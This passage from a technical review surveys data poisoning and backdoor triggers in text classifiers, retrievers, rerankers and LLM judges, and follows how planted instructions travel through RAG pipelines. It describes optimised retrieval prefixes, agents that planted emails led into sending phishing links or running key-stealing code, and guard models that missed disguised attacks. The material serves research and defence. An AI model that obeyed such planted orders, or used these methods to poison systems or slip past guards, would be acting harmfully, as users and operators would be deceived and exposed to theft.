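A company that notices something odd about how its classifier treats one phrase can search the training data for it. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues made that search useless. They wanted a sentiment classifier to call any sentence positive if it contained a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film, and they did it with training examples that never mention the phrase. (The universal triggers that Wallace had helped find a year earlier exploit a model as it is, so the attacker can't choose the phrase.)

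They started with negative sentences about the film and labelled them positive. A program then replaced words until none of the title was left. To choose a replacement, it simulated one step of training on the altered example,

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$$

and calculated which new word would make the updated weights $\theta'$ most likely to misjudge sentences that contain the title. This is HotFlip's search applied to training data. The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, so the program averaged over several models that the attacker had trained.

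The victim's training set had 67,439 examples. Fifty poisoned examples, equal to 0.07% of that total, made the classifier misjudge 49% of negative sentences about the film, even though none of the fifty contained the trigger phrase. Fifty examples that did contain the phrase worked every time, for all three phrases tested, so concealing it roughly halved the attack's success rate in this case. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

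*Rapid Poison* (2026) used a similar method on a classifier that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The attacker picks a subject, such as Harry Potter, and leaves it out of all the poisoned training examples. Mentioning that subject later makes harmful prompts look safe to the classifier. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier missed 87% of harmful prompts that mentioned the subject.

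### How contrastive training binds a trigger to passages

An attacker can poison an embedder even though it has no labels to flip. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) taught a dense retriever to match questions that contain grammatical errors with passages that contain them. The attacker then adds passages with errors to the collection, and the retriever returns them to people who make grammatical mistakes in their questions.

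The attack relies on the usual contrastive loss, which rewards a retriever for scoring a question's own passage above irrelevant ones. With dot-product scores, a training step moves the query vector $\mathbf{q}$ in the direction

$$\mathbf{d}^+-\sum_j p_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where $\mathbf{d}^+$ is the vector of the right passage, the sum covers that passage and the irrelevant ones, and $p_j$ is the share of the total that passage $j$ has in the loss's fraction. The query moves towards its own passage and away from whichever irrelevant passages currently score well. The trigger then takes hold as follows:

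1. The attacker takes correctly matched pairs of questions and passages and puts grammatical errors into both. The pairs stay correct, so a person who checks the matches will find nothing wrong.
2. Training pulls the vectors of each pair together. It does this by changing weights that the retriever uses for all texts.
3. The poisoned pairs cover many subjects, so what one pair teaches about its subject has little to do with the next. But they all have errors in common, and the changes that bring faulty questions closer to faulty passages add up.
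4. After training, errors shift a question's vector by some amount $\mathbf{t}$ and a passage's vector by some amount $\mathbf{u}$, and $\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is large.

If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the vectors that the question and the passage would have without errors, the score becomes

$$(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{t})\cdot(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{u})=\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{b}$$

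This is a simplification, because in a real network the shift also depends on the rest of the text. If the right passage scores 0.8 and an unrelated advertisement 0.2, and we ignore the last two terms, the advertisement outranks the right passage when $\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is above 0.6. When the question has no errors, $\mathbf{t}$ is zero and the advertisement stays at 0.2.

Long and colleagues put errors copied from student essays into 20% of the training pairs for the retriever DPR. They also put errors into 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the collection. On five sets of questions, at least one of these passages reached the top five for 8.8–52.2% of questions containing errors and 0.3–1.5% of questions without them. For questions without errors, the retriever still found the right passage about as often as a normal one.

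Those results don't show how often an unpoisoned DPR would return faulty passages for faulty questions. In a smaller test with Contriever, the planted passages reached the top five for 1.6% of faulty questions with the normal version and 8.9% with the poisoned one.

The attack's success depends heavily on how the victim chooses irrelevant passages for training. The next table shows how often a planted passage reached the top five on one set of questions. Passages "from the batch" belong to other questions in the same training step, while "BM25" passages look relevant but lack the answer.

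| Irrelevant passages in training | Questions with errors (%) | Questions without errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 127 from the batch | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| 127 from the batch, none of them poisoned | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| 63 from the batch, 64 from BM25 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 63 from the batch, none of them poisoned, 64 from BM25 | 50.1 | 7.2 |
| 128 from BM25 | 59.9 | 14.5 |

Long and colleagues attribute this to which irrelevant passages contain errors. With 20% of the pairs poisoned, about 25 of the 127 irrelevant passages from the batch also have errors. If every passage had them, $\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ would raise all the scores equally and cancel out of the loss, so learning to match errors would not reduce the loss. BM25 passages come almost entirely from clean text, which makes errors a reliable sign of the right passage.

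That can't be the whole explanation, because removing poisoned passages from the batch raised the success rate only to 8.4% when there were no BM25 passages. How hard the passages are to reject may also matter. Passages from the batch are mostly about other subjects, so the retriever can reject them without using errors, whereas BM25 passages share the question's subject and vocabulary. Training on misleading passages is meant to make retrievers rely less on shared words, but here it also makes them rely more on shared errors.

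Researchers have similarly poisoned contrastive models that match images with text. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that Carlini and Terzis succeeded by poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data. It notes that such an attack changes the layout of the embedding space, not just one decision boundary, so a classifier built on the embeddings can inherit the trigger. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), the attacker writes only text, linking a word or sentence to a chosen kind of image, and has no guarantee that the developer will train on that text.

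### Poisoned retrievers and rerankers

An attacker who publishes a trained retriever can build a trigger into it without adding any documents to the collection it searches. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, trained versions of E5 and Contriever to return an existing Wikipedia article about Pavia Cathedral whenever a question contained the word "author". They used 27,500 normal training examples and 2,750 poisoned ones.

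The experiment targeted an AI agent that searches several times before it answers. On two sets of 1,000 questions with the trigger added, the cathedral article was among the top three results in every round of searching for 99.8–100% of questions. Without the trigger, it appeared there at least once for 1.8–2.7%. The trigger lowered the F1 score of the agent's answers by 22 to 30 percentage points compared with the same retriever on normal questions. The attack lasts partly because this agent sends the original question, trigger included, with each new query. An agent that sent only its own wording might drop the trigger after the first search.

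*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires almost no training and none of the original training data. The researchers calculated changes to a small part of a retriever's weights that would make it favour chosen passages for 100 chosen questions, then made small corrections to protect other searches. They tested the smallest Qwen3 embedder and BGE-M3. On MS MARCO, the average number of malicious passages in the top five rose from 1.87 to 4.84. On another dataset, it rose only from 4.72 to 5.00, because the passages already ranked highly before the editing.

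Poisoned training data can also plant triggers in LLM rerankers and other LLM judges. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the judges' training data. The resulting reranker put the poisoned document first 97% of the time, and a toxicity judge classified 89% of toxic prompts as harmless. Adding a single-token trigger to 1% of the training data for a model that grades answers tripled the attacker's score.

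### What the attacker needs to control

Unlike corpus poisoning, all the attacks in this section require some way to change the weights.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Hostile documents needed in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning | The search collection | Yes |
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | 1% of training messages | No |
| Concealed examples | 0.07% of training examples | No |
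| Grammatical errors as a trigger | 20% of training pairs | Yes |
| Poisoned BERT | Weights that the victim will fine-tune | No |
| Retriever trained to return one article | Weights that the victim will use as they are | No |
| Retriever with edited weights | Weights that the victim will use as they are | Only if the chosen passages aren't there yet |

Long and colleagues' attack poisons one in five training pairs, which is a lot. An outsider could hardly get that much into a company's private data, but someone who publishes a training set could poison that share of it. Publishing poisoned weights is easier because anyone can upload a model, though the attacker still has to persuade people to download it.

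Some trigger attacks work without access to training. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, also describes documents that a normal retriever returns only when the query contains a certain trigger. Planting such documents is a form of corpus poisoning.

### A trigger that looks like an order

Suppose an attacker trains a reranker to give a high score to any passage that contains "Rank this page first", then publishes the model. Someone who tests it may mistake the page's rise for evidence that rerankers follow instructions, when the attacker trained the model to respond to that phrase and could have used any other. Kurita and colleagues used meaningless letters as triggers, and they worked in nearly every case on sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

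Negating the order may expose the trick, since the negated sentence will probably raise the score too. A careful attacker could avoid exposure by also training the model to give low scores to passages that contain the negated sentence. The reversing part $r$ would then be large, as it would be for a model that follows instructions.

A more informative test would use instructions that the attacker probably didn't include in training, such as a request for last place or the same instruction in another language. A model that follows instructions should respond correctly to many of these. A trigger might also work with close paraphrases, but it probably wouldn't work with requests for something different. None of this affects the results for widely used rerankers unless someone poisoned them, which nobody has suggested.

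### Which defences worked

Nelson and colleagues tried to catch bad messages before the filter learned from them. Their defence trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it makes that filter much worse at recognising legitimate mail. It caught every dictionary-attack message and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect the focused attack, which harms a message that hasn't arrived yet. They also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to the shifted scores. They report that legitimate mail then never landed in the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure".

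The concealed examples were harder to find. Many of them read badly, so Wallace, Zhao and colleagues ranked 6,970 of the training examples by perplexity. Inspecting the 622 with the highest perplexity found only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, because many genuine film reviews are also oddly written. Ranking examples by how close their embeddings were to those of misclassified sentences worked better, finding 42 of the 50 among 1,555 examples, but the defender must already know the trigger phrase. Stopping training early also weakened a trigger but somewhat reduced accuracy. Wallace and colleagues point out that a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't tell how early to stop.

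Someone who has only the finished model can test words one by one for triggers. Kurita and colleagues measured how often each word in the vocabulary flipped a label and compared this with the word's frequency. Their triggers stood out as rare words with very high flip rates in the sentiment and toxicity classifiers, but less clearly in the spam filter. The test would miss a trigger made of several words.

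More training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a trigger. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and smaller batches cut the flip rate of Kurita and colleagues' sentiment classifier from 100% to 50–63%, but the rate for their toxicity classifier stayed above 80%. Xu, Hua and Xiao fine-tuned their poisoned E5 on 27,500 clean examples for up to 30 rounds, with and without first removing 30% of its weights. Questions with the trigger still got much worse answers, with F1 at least 23 points lower. A third method, which plants a known trigger and then trains it away in the hope of removing the unknown one too, completely removed the known trigger but not the original.

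Detectors that look for unusual query vectors did well on these poisoned retrievers at first. Xu and colleagues then showed that an attacker can make such detectors less reliable while keeping the trigger.

Merging a suspect model's weights with those of another model looks more promising for LLM judges. Tong and colleagues found that this cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero without hurting performance. Xu and colleagues didn't test merging on their retrievers.

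Filters that flag passages with low probability or long vectors failed against the grammar attack because a few mistakes barely change either measure. Paraphrasing the question worked much better. In one test, using ChatGPT to paraphrase questions with grammatical errors cut the share that had a planted passage in the top five results from 6.6% to 0.1%. Long and colleagues doubt that developers would do this without knowing about the attack, and paraphrasing can also change what a question means. It would probably do little against a trigger like "author", since a good paraphrase of "Who is the author of this book?" may well keep the word.

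## Whether planted text survives a full retrieval pipeline

Most experiments so far have tested attacks on one model at a time. In a pipeline, text that works against one model may fail against the next.

Two studies followed planted text through several stages of a retrieval pipeline, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most of their attacks failed before the last stage, and concluded that earlier research had overstated the danger. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) got a single planted document into the top five results for nearly every question, and the document often changed what the LLM did next.

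### A shopping assistant in three stages

Yin and colleagues built a small shopping assistant on Amazon's public product-search data, using each product's title and bullet points. For each search, a retriever (BM25 in one version, the embedder BGE-large in the other) picks ten products. An LLM reranker orders them, and a generator receives the top five and recommends three. Qwen3-8B is both the reranker and the generator.

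The researchers first ran 200 searches per retriever without any attack and noted which product the reranker put in tenth place. They then added hostile text to that product's listing, indexed it again and repeated the search. They measured three things:

- Retrieval survival is the share of attacked listings that the retriever still puts among its ten products.
- Reranking exposure is the share that the reranker puts in its top five, so that the generator receives them.
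- Generation success is the share of products whose title appears in the generator's recommendations.

Without an attack, the product in tenth place never reaches the generator, so generation success starts from zero. A listing has to pass every stage, which makes its chance of success a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{recommended})=P(\text{retrieved})\cdot P(\text{top five}\mid\text{retrieved})\cdot P(\text{recommended}\mid\text{top five})$$

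They tried seven attacks. The override order is the one with which Qian and colleagues redefined relevance, and its wording is the same for every listing. In the two CORE attacks, an LLM writes promotional text for one particular search, in the style of either a customer review or reasoned buying advice. The examples it imitates praise a product but give no orders to a model. In TAP, an LLM writes orders and sales claims, gets feedback on how the target model ranked the product, and revises them. The other three, SRP, RAF and STS, use the model's weights to find about 30 tokens that promote the product. (RAF is the attack by Xing and colleagues described earlier.)

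The table gives percentages averaged over the two retrievers. For the last column, the researchers skipped the new search and placed the attacked listing tenth in the reranker's input.

| Attack | Retrieved | In the reranker's top five | Recommended | Recommended if retrieval is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override order | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| CORE, review | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
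| CORE, buying advice | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| TAP | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| SRP | 76.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| RAF | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| STS | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Out of every 100 listings that contain the override order, the retriever drops 41, the reranker puts about 20 of the remaining 59 in its top five, and the generator recommends 15. TAP loses most of its listings at the reranker, which puts only 49% of the retrieved ones in its top five. The generator then recommends 94% of those, which makes sense because an LLM refined the text using a model's responses.

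All the attacks did better when the product started in sixth place, just outside the generator's input. The override order then succeeded in 29% of cases, TAP in 56% and the CORE attacks in 66–70%, but the three gradient-based attacks still succeeded in less than 5%.

### Why orders hurt retrieval

The override instruction is unrelated to the customer's search, so with BM25 it can only lower a listing's score, as the planted word "relevant" did. The instruction did less harm with BGE-large, which still retrieved 68% of the listings, compared with 50.5% for BM25.

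Yin and colleagues didn't add neutral text of the same length, so their results can't show whether an instruction does more harm than other unrelated text. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. For each query, they planted five documents containing the full query, followed by an instruction, by unrelated text from the collection, or by nothing. They used two small collections of scientific and medical texts.

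With latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives vectors from word counts, documents containing an order did better than those containing unrelated text, reaching the top ten for 13.3 percentage points more queries on the medical collection. So an order seems to hurt retrieval because it is off the subject, with no further penalty for being an order. With the embedder BGE-small, the query alone got planted documents into the top ten every time. Adding an order left this at 100% on one collection and lowered it to 98.8% on the other. Sung and colleagues didn't test the unrelated text on BGE-small.

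Planted text that repeats the query can benefit from the retrieval step. The CORE attack written as buying advice was the only one that did clearly better in the full pipeline than with guaranteed retrieval. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the LLM, which tends to repeat the customer's query in the text and so raises the listing in the search results. This is a form of query injection written in fluent prose.

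### What the pipeline did and didn't stop

Gradient-based attacks "largely collapse before reaching the generator", as Yin and colleagues write, but they also barely worked on the generator itself. When the researchers gave ten products directly to the generator, with the attacked listing in tenth place, it recommended that product in only 1.0–2.2% of cases. Retrieval and reranking therefore explain little of the attacks' failure, which is surprising because the attacks had full access to the weights of the same Qwen3-8B model.

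The override order, by contrast, succeeds nearly three times as often when retrieval is guaranteed. Losses at the retriever explain only part of this difference. The reranker put 69% of the attacked listings in its top five when retrieval was guaranteed, but only 35% of those that a real search retrieved. The listing's position may account for much of this gap.

To measure the effect of position, the researchers kept the other eight products where they were and swapped the attacked listing between sixth and tenth place. They gave the same list to the reranker and, separately, to the generator. These are the percentages for products that had originally come tenth:

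| Attack | In the reranker's top three, from sixth place | In the reranker's top three, from tenth place | Recommended by the generator, from sixth place | Recommended by the generator, from tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override order | 31.2 | 66.2 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| CORE, review | 43.5 | 61.5 | 40.2 | 30.2 |
| CORE, buying advice | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.2 | 30.5 |
| TAP | 40.0 | 57.8 | 86.5 | 77.5 |

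The attacks worked better on the reranker when the listing came late and better on the generator when it came early. Both are the same Qwen3-8B model, so the difference must come from the task and the prompt. No matching test used unaltered listings, so these positions might help any product, even one whose listing contains no attack.

These opposite effects can both help an attacker. A listing that barely passes retrieval appears late in the reranker's input, where the attack works best. If the reranker then moves it to the top, it appears early in the generator's input, where the attack also works well. The test with guaranteed retrieval always put the listing in tenth place, so it probably overstated how well the override order works on a reranker.

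### A prefix for the embedder and an order for the LLM

Chang and colleagues started with a harder case, a planted document that contained only an instruction to answer "Yes" to any question. They tested it on 100 questions from each of 11 public search benchmarks, and it never reached the top five results.

They then split the document into two parts. One is the order, which is meant for the LLM at the end. The other is a short prefix whose only purpose is to get the document retrieved. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the order and $E$ the embedder, the attacker looks for the prefix $x$ that maximises

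$$f(x)=\cos\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\|\,a)\big)$$

where $x\,\|\,a$ is the prefix followed by the order. As in Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack on a closed OpenAI embedder, the attacker needs only the vectors that the service returns. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which works like this:

1. Give every token in the vocabulary the same probability at each position of the prefix.
2. Draw several thousand random prefixes and compute $f$ for each.
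3. Keep the best fifth.
4. Raise the probability of tokens that are common at a given position among the prefixes kept, then draw again.

If $\hat p_i(v)$ is the share of the best prefixes that have token $v$ at position $i$, the update is

$$p_i^{\text{new}}(v)=(1-\alpha)\,p_i(v)+\alpha\,\hat p_i(v)$$

with $\alpha=0.55$. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the program keeps 1,000 prefixes. A token that appears at some position in just one of them goes from a probability of 0.00002 there to about 0.00056, a 28-fold increase. A token that appears in none of them loses more than half its probability. After up to 30 rounds, most of the probability lies on tokens that raise the similarity.

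The method simplifies by treating each position separately, but many embedders average over a text's tokens and so are not very sensitive to token order. A search costs about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's small embedder.

The next table shows how often the planted document reached the top five, in percent, with a free embedder called GTE-ModernBERT.

| Benchmark | No prefix | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
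|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0 | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0 | 10.2 | 62.4 | 99.8 |
| TREC-COVID (coronavirus research) | 0 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 87.6 |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0 | 1.8 | 16.6 | 77.5 |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 0 | 7.9 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 0 | 28.4 | 63.0 | 94.1 |

With ten tokens, the attack's success rate was above 97% on eight of the benchmarks. Collection size made little difference, even though FEVER has 5.4 million documents and NFCorpus only a few thousand. The attack was more likely to fail when the genuine documents matched the question closely. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document's similarity to the question averaged 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

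Newer or larger embedders weren't safer. On questions about finance, the attack reached the top five almost every time with all eight embedders tested, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. Prefixes built for one embedder also worked on others much better than the white-box passages described earlier. Prefixes built for OpenAI's embedder reached the top five in 74% of cases on average across the models tested, but those built for the smallest Qwen3 embedder did so in only 10% of cases when used against OpenAI's.

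Shared words are a likely reason. The prefix for one question about a series of fantasy books contained "series", "worlds", "enslaved", "alien" and "fantasy", all of which are in the question. The search that produced the prefix was not designed to look for the question's keywords.

An attacker who knows the question can also paste it in front of the instruction. Chang and colleagues found this much weaker than their optimised prefix on some benchmarks, with a success rate of only about 20% on ArguAna. In their email tests, though, a pasted question got the document into the top five every time in four of five settings. The optimised prefix makes an attack more reliable but isn't always necessary.

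### What happened after retrieval

In a simple RAG system, one planted document made most of the 11 open LLMs tested answer "Yes" to nearly every question. Larger models weren't safer, and instruction-tuned models were generally easier to hijack than their base versions, as one would expect if the models were following the planted instruction.

Chang and colleagues then tested AI agents that search a person's email and can send messages or run programs. They used ten questions about a real collection of company emails and planted one email for each. The prefix got the email into the top five in at least 98% of cases, even though the agents often reworded the question before searching. But the results after that varied widely:

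- The order to answer "Yes" worked in at most 16% of runs with GPT-4o and 4% with the smaller GPT-4o mini.
- An order to send a phishing link to all of the user's contacts worked in 92–98% of runs with GPT-4o and 58–84% with GPT-4o mini.
- An order to run a program that steals a private key worked in 2–4% of runs with a single GPT-4o agent, but in 72–80% with a team of GPT-4o agents.

The researchers suggest that the agent running the program has less reason to refuse because it gets the request from a teammate and never processes the planted email itself. The test used only ten questions and both models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

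*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of text that an LLM receives but ignores. The researchers selected 104 planted pages that had all reached the top five results, and gave those results to two small LLMs, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. They couldn't confirm any case where a model carried out the planted order, though four cases per model and prompt remained unclear. This is weak evidence of safety, because they settled on the criteria for success after looking at preliminary labels. But it does mean a retrieval rate can't stand in for an attack success rate.

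### Why the results conflict less than they seem to

The two main studies measured different things at the retriever. Chang and colleagues planted an instruction on its own, which had no chance of matching a question, and it was retrieved 0% of the time. Yin and colleagues added an instruction to a product listing that already ranked in the top ten, and the listing stayed there in 59% of cases because most of its text still matched the search. In both studies, adding text related to the query raised the rate to around 95%.

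The other difference is the reranker, which Chang and colleagues left out. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, ran the same attacks with and without one. For each of 500 questions, they planted five documents meant to make an LLM give a particular wrong answer. Contriever retrieved 100 passages, and a cross-encoder they had trained only on clean data selected the top five. The figures are success rates in percent.

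| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | Electra reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to give the wrong answer | 67.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Claim that the right answer is outdated | 85.8 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Pasted question and a false passage | 72.6 | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| Pasted question and a false passage written to suit rerankers | 91.8 | 63.0 | 66.8 |

The reranker stopped nearly all the plain orders. The passages in the last row got through much more often because an LLM wrote them according to four rules: state the answer immediately, sound authoritative, add plausible context and stay on topic. This attack needs no access to the reranker. An attacker with the reranker's weights could also change about five characters per passage, which raised the success rate to 72.2% with MiniLM.

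The reranker doesn't fully explain why the orders failed. Yang and colleagues describe adding the user's question to every candidate passage before reranking, so that planted passages no longer gain from already containing it. Tamber and Lin had found that a MiniLM reranker responds strongly to pasted queries, so this step may matter a lot, but Yang and colleagues don't report results without it. However, when they replaced Contriever with the retriever ANCE on a set of harder questions, the plain order succeeded in 64.0% of cases despite the reranker. This may be because ANCE retrieved poor passages, since a reranker can only choose among those it receives.

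The type of reranker probably matters too. When retrieval was guaranteed, the shopping assistant's LLM reranker moved the override order into the top five in 69% of cases, while these cross-encoders kept orders out in most tests. The comparison is loose because the studies used different orders and data, but it fits the evidence that LLM rerankers follow instructions in documents.

Planted text tends to succeed at the stages its author prepared it for. An instruction meant for the generator usually makes a document a worse match in an embedder, but a prefix can make up for this. Chang and colleagues didn't test a reranker, so it is unknown whether the prefix would also get the document past one. Each of their prefixes targets one question, so an attacker who wants to cover many questions has to plant many documents.

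But the attacker may not need the query's exact wording. In a test by Sung and colleagues on 162 long queries, five documents containing two random words from the query reached the top ten in 39.5% of cases, and four words raised this to 89.5%. The test used a small collection and a combination of BM25 and latent semantic analysis, so the results may not apply to modern embedders.

The shopping study is narrow too, covering one kind of search and one model, which the researchers chose partly because it was known to be vulnerable. Real shops also rank products by ratings and sales, which are harder to fake than a description. But nobody optimised the attacks against the whole pipeline, and an attacker who did might get better results.

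### Guards that know the attack

Yin and colleagues also tested whether guard models could detect the attacked listings. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for prompt injection, detected the override order with an F1 score of 95.6%. On the two CORE attacks, which were the most successful in the full pipeline, it scored only 0.5% and 0%. Of two larger guards, Llama Guard 4 scored 11.3% on both CORE attacks and Qwen3Guard scored 1.0% on both. These failures aren't surprising, since CORE's text reads like advertising and needn't contain any order or harmful content.

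The researchers then fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on attacked and clean listings from 104 searches. On new searches, it scored between 90.4% and 98.6% on all seven attacks, but it had trained on all seven. The CORE texts also imitate fixed examples with similar headings, so the guard may have learned to recognise that format. The test doesn't show how well it would detect an attack it hadn't trained on, or text rewritten to avoid it.

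False alarms are a problem for the guard, as they were for Tamber and Lin's detectors. When clean listings outnumbered attacked ones nine to one, as in a top ten with one attacked listing, 25–34% of the guard's alarms were false.

Zhou and colleagues trained a filter that combines a page's relevance with signs of keyword stuffing and wording typical of instructions. The filter removes suspicious pages before they enter the LLM's prompt and replaces them with the next results. With BM25, it cut the share of planted pages in the top ten from 94.1% to 15.8% and hardly changed ordinary rankings. Here too, all four page designs in the test had appeared in the training data.

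Simpler defences did little against the optimised prefixes. Rewording the question before the search lowered the planted text's retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most benchmarks, and attackers recovered the loss by optimising for several wordings at once. A perplexity filter worked at first, because planted documents had an average perplexity of 154, compared with 47 for genuine ones. Chang and colleagues then repeated the planted text within each document, so that it appeared twice, which lowered the perplexity to 14. A filter that also checked for repetition would catch this version.

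## Whether pretraining alone makes a scoring model respond to instructions

In the experiments so far, many LLM rerankers have obeyed planted orders, but no spam filter, embedder or BERT-type reranker clearly has. Instruction tuning is the obvious explanation, but it is unproven because the models tested also differ in size, pretraining text and how they produce a score. MonoT5, which had no instruction tuning, raised passages more for "relevant: false" than for "relevant: true", and a BERT router reacted in opposite ways to two wordings of the same order. Qwen3-0.6B, which is instruction-tuned, often followed planted orders. Tuning isn't always enough, since Flan-T5 is also instruction-tuned and mostly ignored the same orders.

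### The case for pretraining

The test is to take a model that has only been pretrained, train it to score documents using examples that contain no instructions, and then add an instruction about the score to a document. If pretraining alone is enough to make the model respond, the score will rise when the instruction is to raise it and fall when the instruction is to lower it.

The best argument that pretraining alone makes a scoring model respond to instructions is that requests in pretraining text are usually followed by text that fulfils them. Pupils using an exercise book are told to list three causes of the First World War, and the answer key lists three. Someone on a forum asks for a shorter version of a paragraph, and the next post supplies it. A model that predicts words makes fewer errors if it learns this pattern. Embedders, rerankers and classifiers built on such a model start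 from its weights, and their later training is comparatively short, so they may retain the pattern.

This argument has two gaps. First, web pages also contain huge numbers of instructions that the text never fulfils, such as "Subscribe to our newsletter" in the middle of an article, so pretraining also teaches a model to continue a text without fulfilling the instruction. Second, when a text does fulfil an instruction, it does so with more text, and hardly any page follows "Rank this page first" with something that resembles a relevance score.

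### How little it takes to make a decoder follow instructions

There is good evidence that models that write text get most of their ability to follow instructions from pretraining. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 1,030 instructions with example answers and trained two pretrained seven-billion-parameter decoders, Llama 2 and OLMo, on the answers alone. They also trained the decoders on single tasks, such as writing poems or solving school maths problems.

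An LLM judge then compared each model's answers to general requests with those of the same decoder after ordinary instruction tuning. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, where 50% would mean equally good answers.

| Training after pretraining | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
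| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Training on answers alone can't teach a model which answer belongs to which instruction, so the models must have learned that in pretraining. Even a model trained only on maths solutions answered most other requests in a general way, though it added the four hash signs and number that end those solutions. Chess was the only single task that didn't produce general answers, and models trained on it replied to almost everything with a chess game.

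Hewitt and colleagues then did without training altogether. They multiplied Llama 2's probability for each next word $w$ after the text $x$ by a factor from three hand-written rules:

$$p(w\mid x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\cdot p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)$$

The rules make the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer, penalise words it has already used, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for. With all three, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, still far below the 50% that would indicate equality. Leaving out any one rule cut the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The researchers consider only one of the three sample answers in the paper really good.

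Some developers now mix instruction data into pretraining, which would make these results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues can't rule that out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers didn't deliberately include instruction data, and the results for OLMo were similar.

Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, found that training the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on 80,000 ordinary web texts did not improve its conversational answers. Its score on a test of such answers went from 3.73 to 3.57 out of 10. When they instead trained it on versions of the texts whose second halves GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten, it scored 7.29, although neither set of texts contained instructions. But GPT-4 Turbo is instruction-tuned, so Mistral may have learned from its continuations to write like an instruction-tuned model.

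Decoders with only pretraining can also obey planted instructions. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) told two versions of Qwen3-4B to act as a company's customer service agent, then sent them messages instructing them to drop that role. The version with only pretraining complied in 65% of cases and the instruction-tuned version in 28%. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that tuned models were generally easier to hijack. Both results make sense if tuning makes models better at following instructions in general and, in some recent models, also better at refusing those they shouldn't follow.

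Wen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the vectors inside each version. It separated attacks from ordinary questions perfectly after the first of the 36 layers, with or without instruction tuning. They conclude that pretraining builds the model's representation of an attack. But a network has done little processing after one layer, so the classifier may have detected only words such as "ignore". When they tested a first-layer classifier on harmless messages that resembled attacks, it ranked an attack above a harmless message 89% of the time instead of 100%.

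### Why a score is different from a sentence

The models in those experiments all generate text, so they can follow an instruction just by continuing the text in a likely way. A scoring model instead converts the same internal activity into a number, and how it does this determines whether an instruction can have the intended effect.

Some rerankers keep the layer that predicts words. MonoT5 compares the logits for "true" and "false", and Qwen3-Reranker those for "yes" and "no". Each logit is roughly a dot product between the network's final vector $\mathbf{h}$ and a vector for the word, so the score is

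$$s=(\mathbf{e}_{\text{yes}}-\mathbf{e}_{\text{no}})\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

Pretraining has already shaped every part of this formula. If a model has learned that "Answer yes" tends to come before "yes", that association can directly affect the score.

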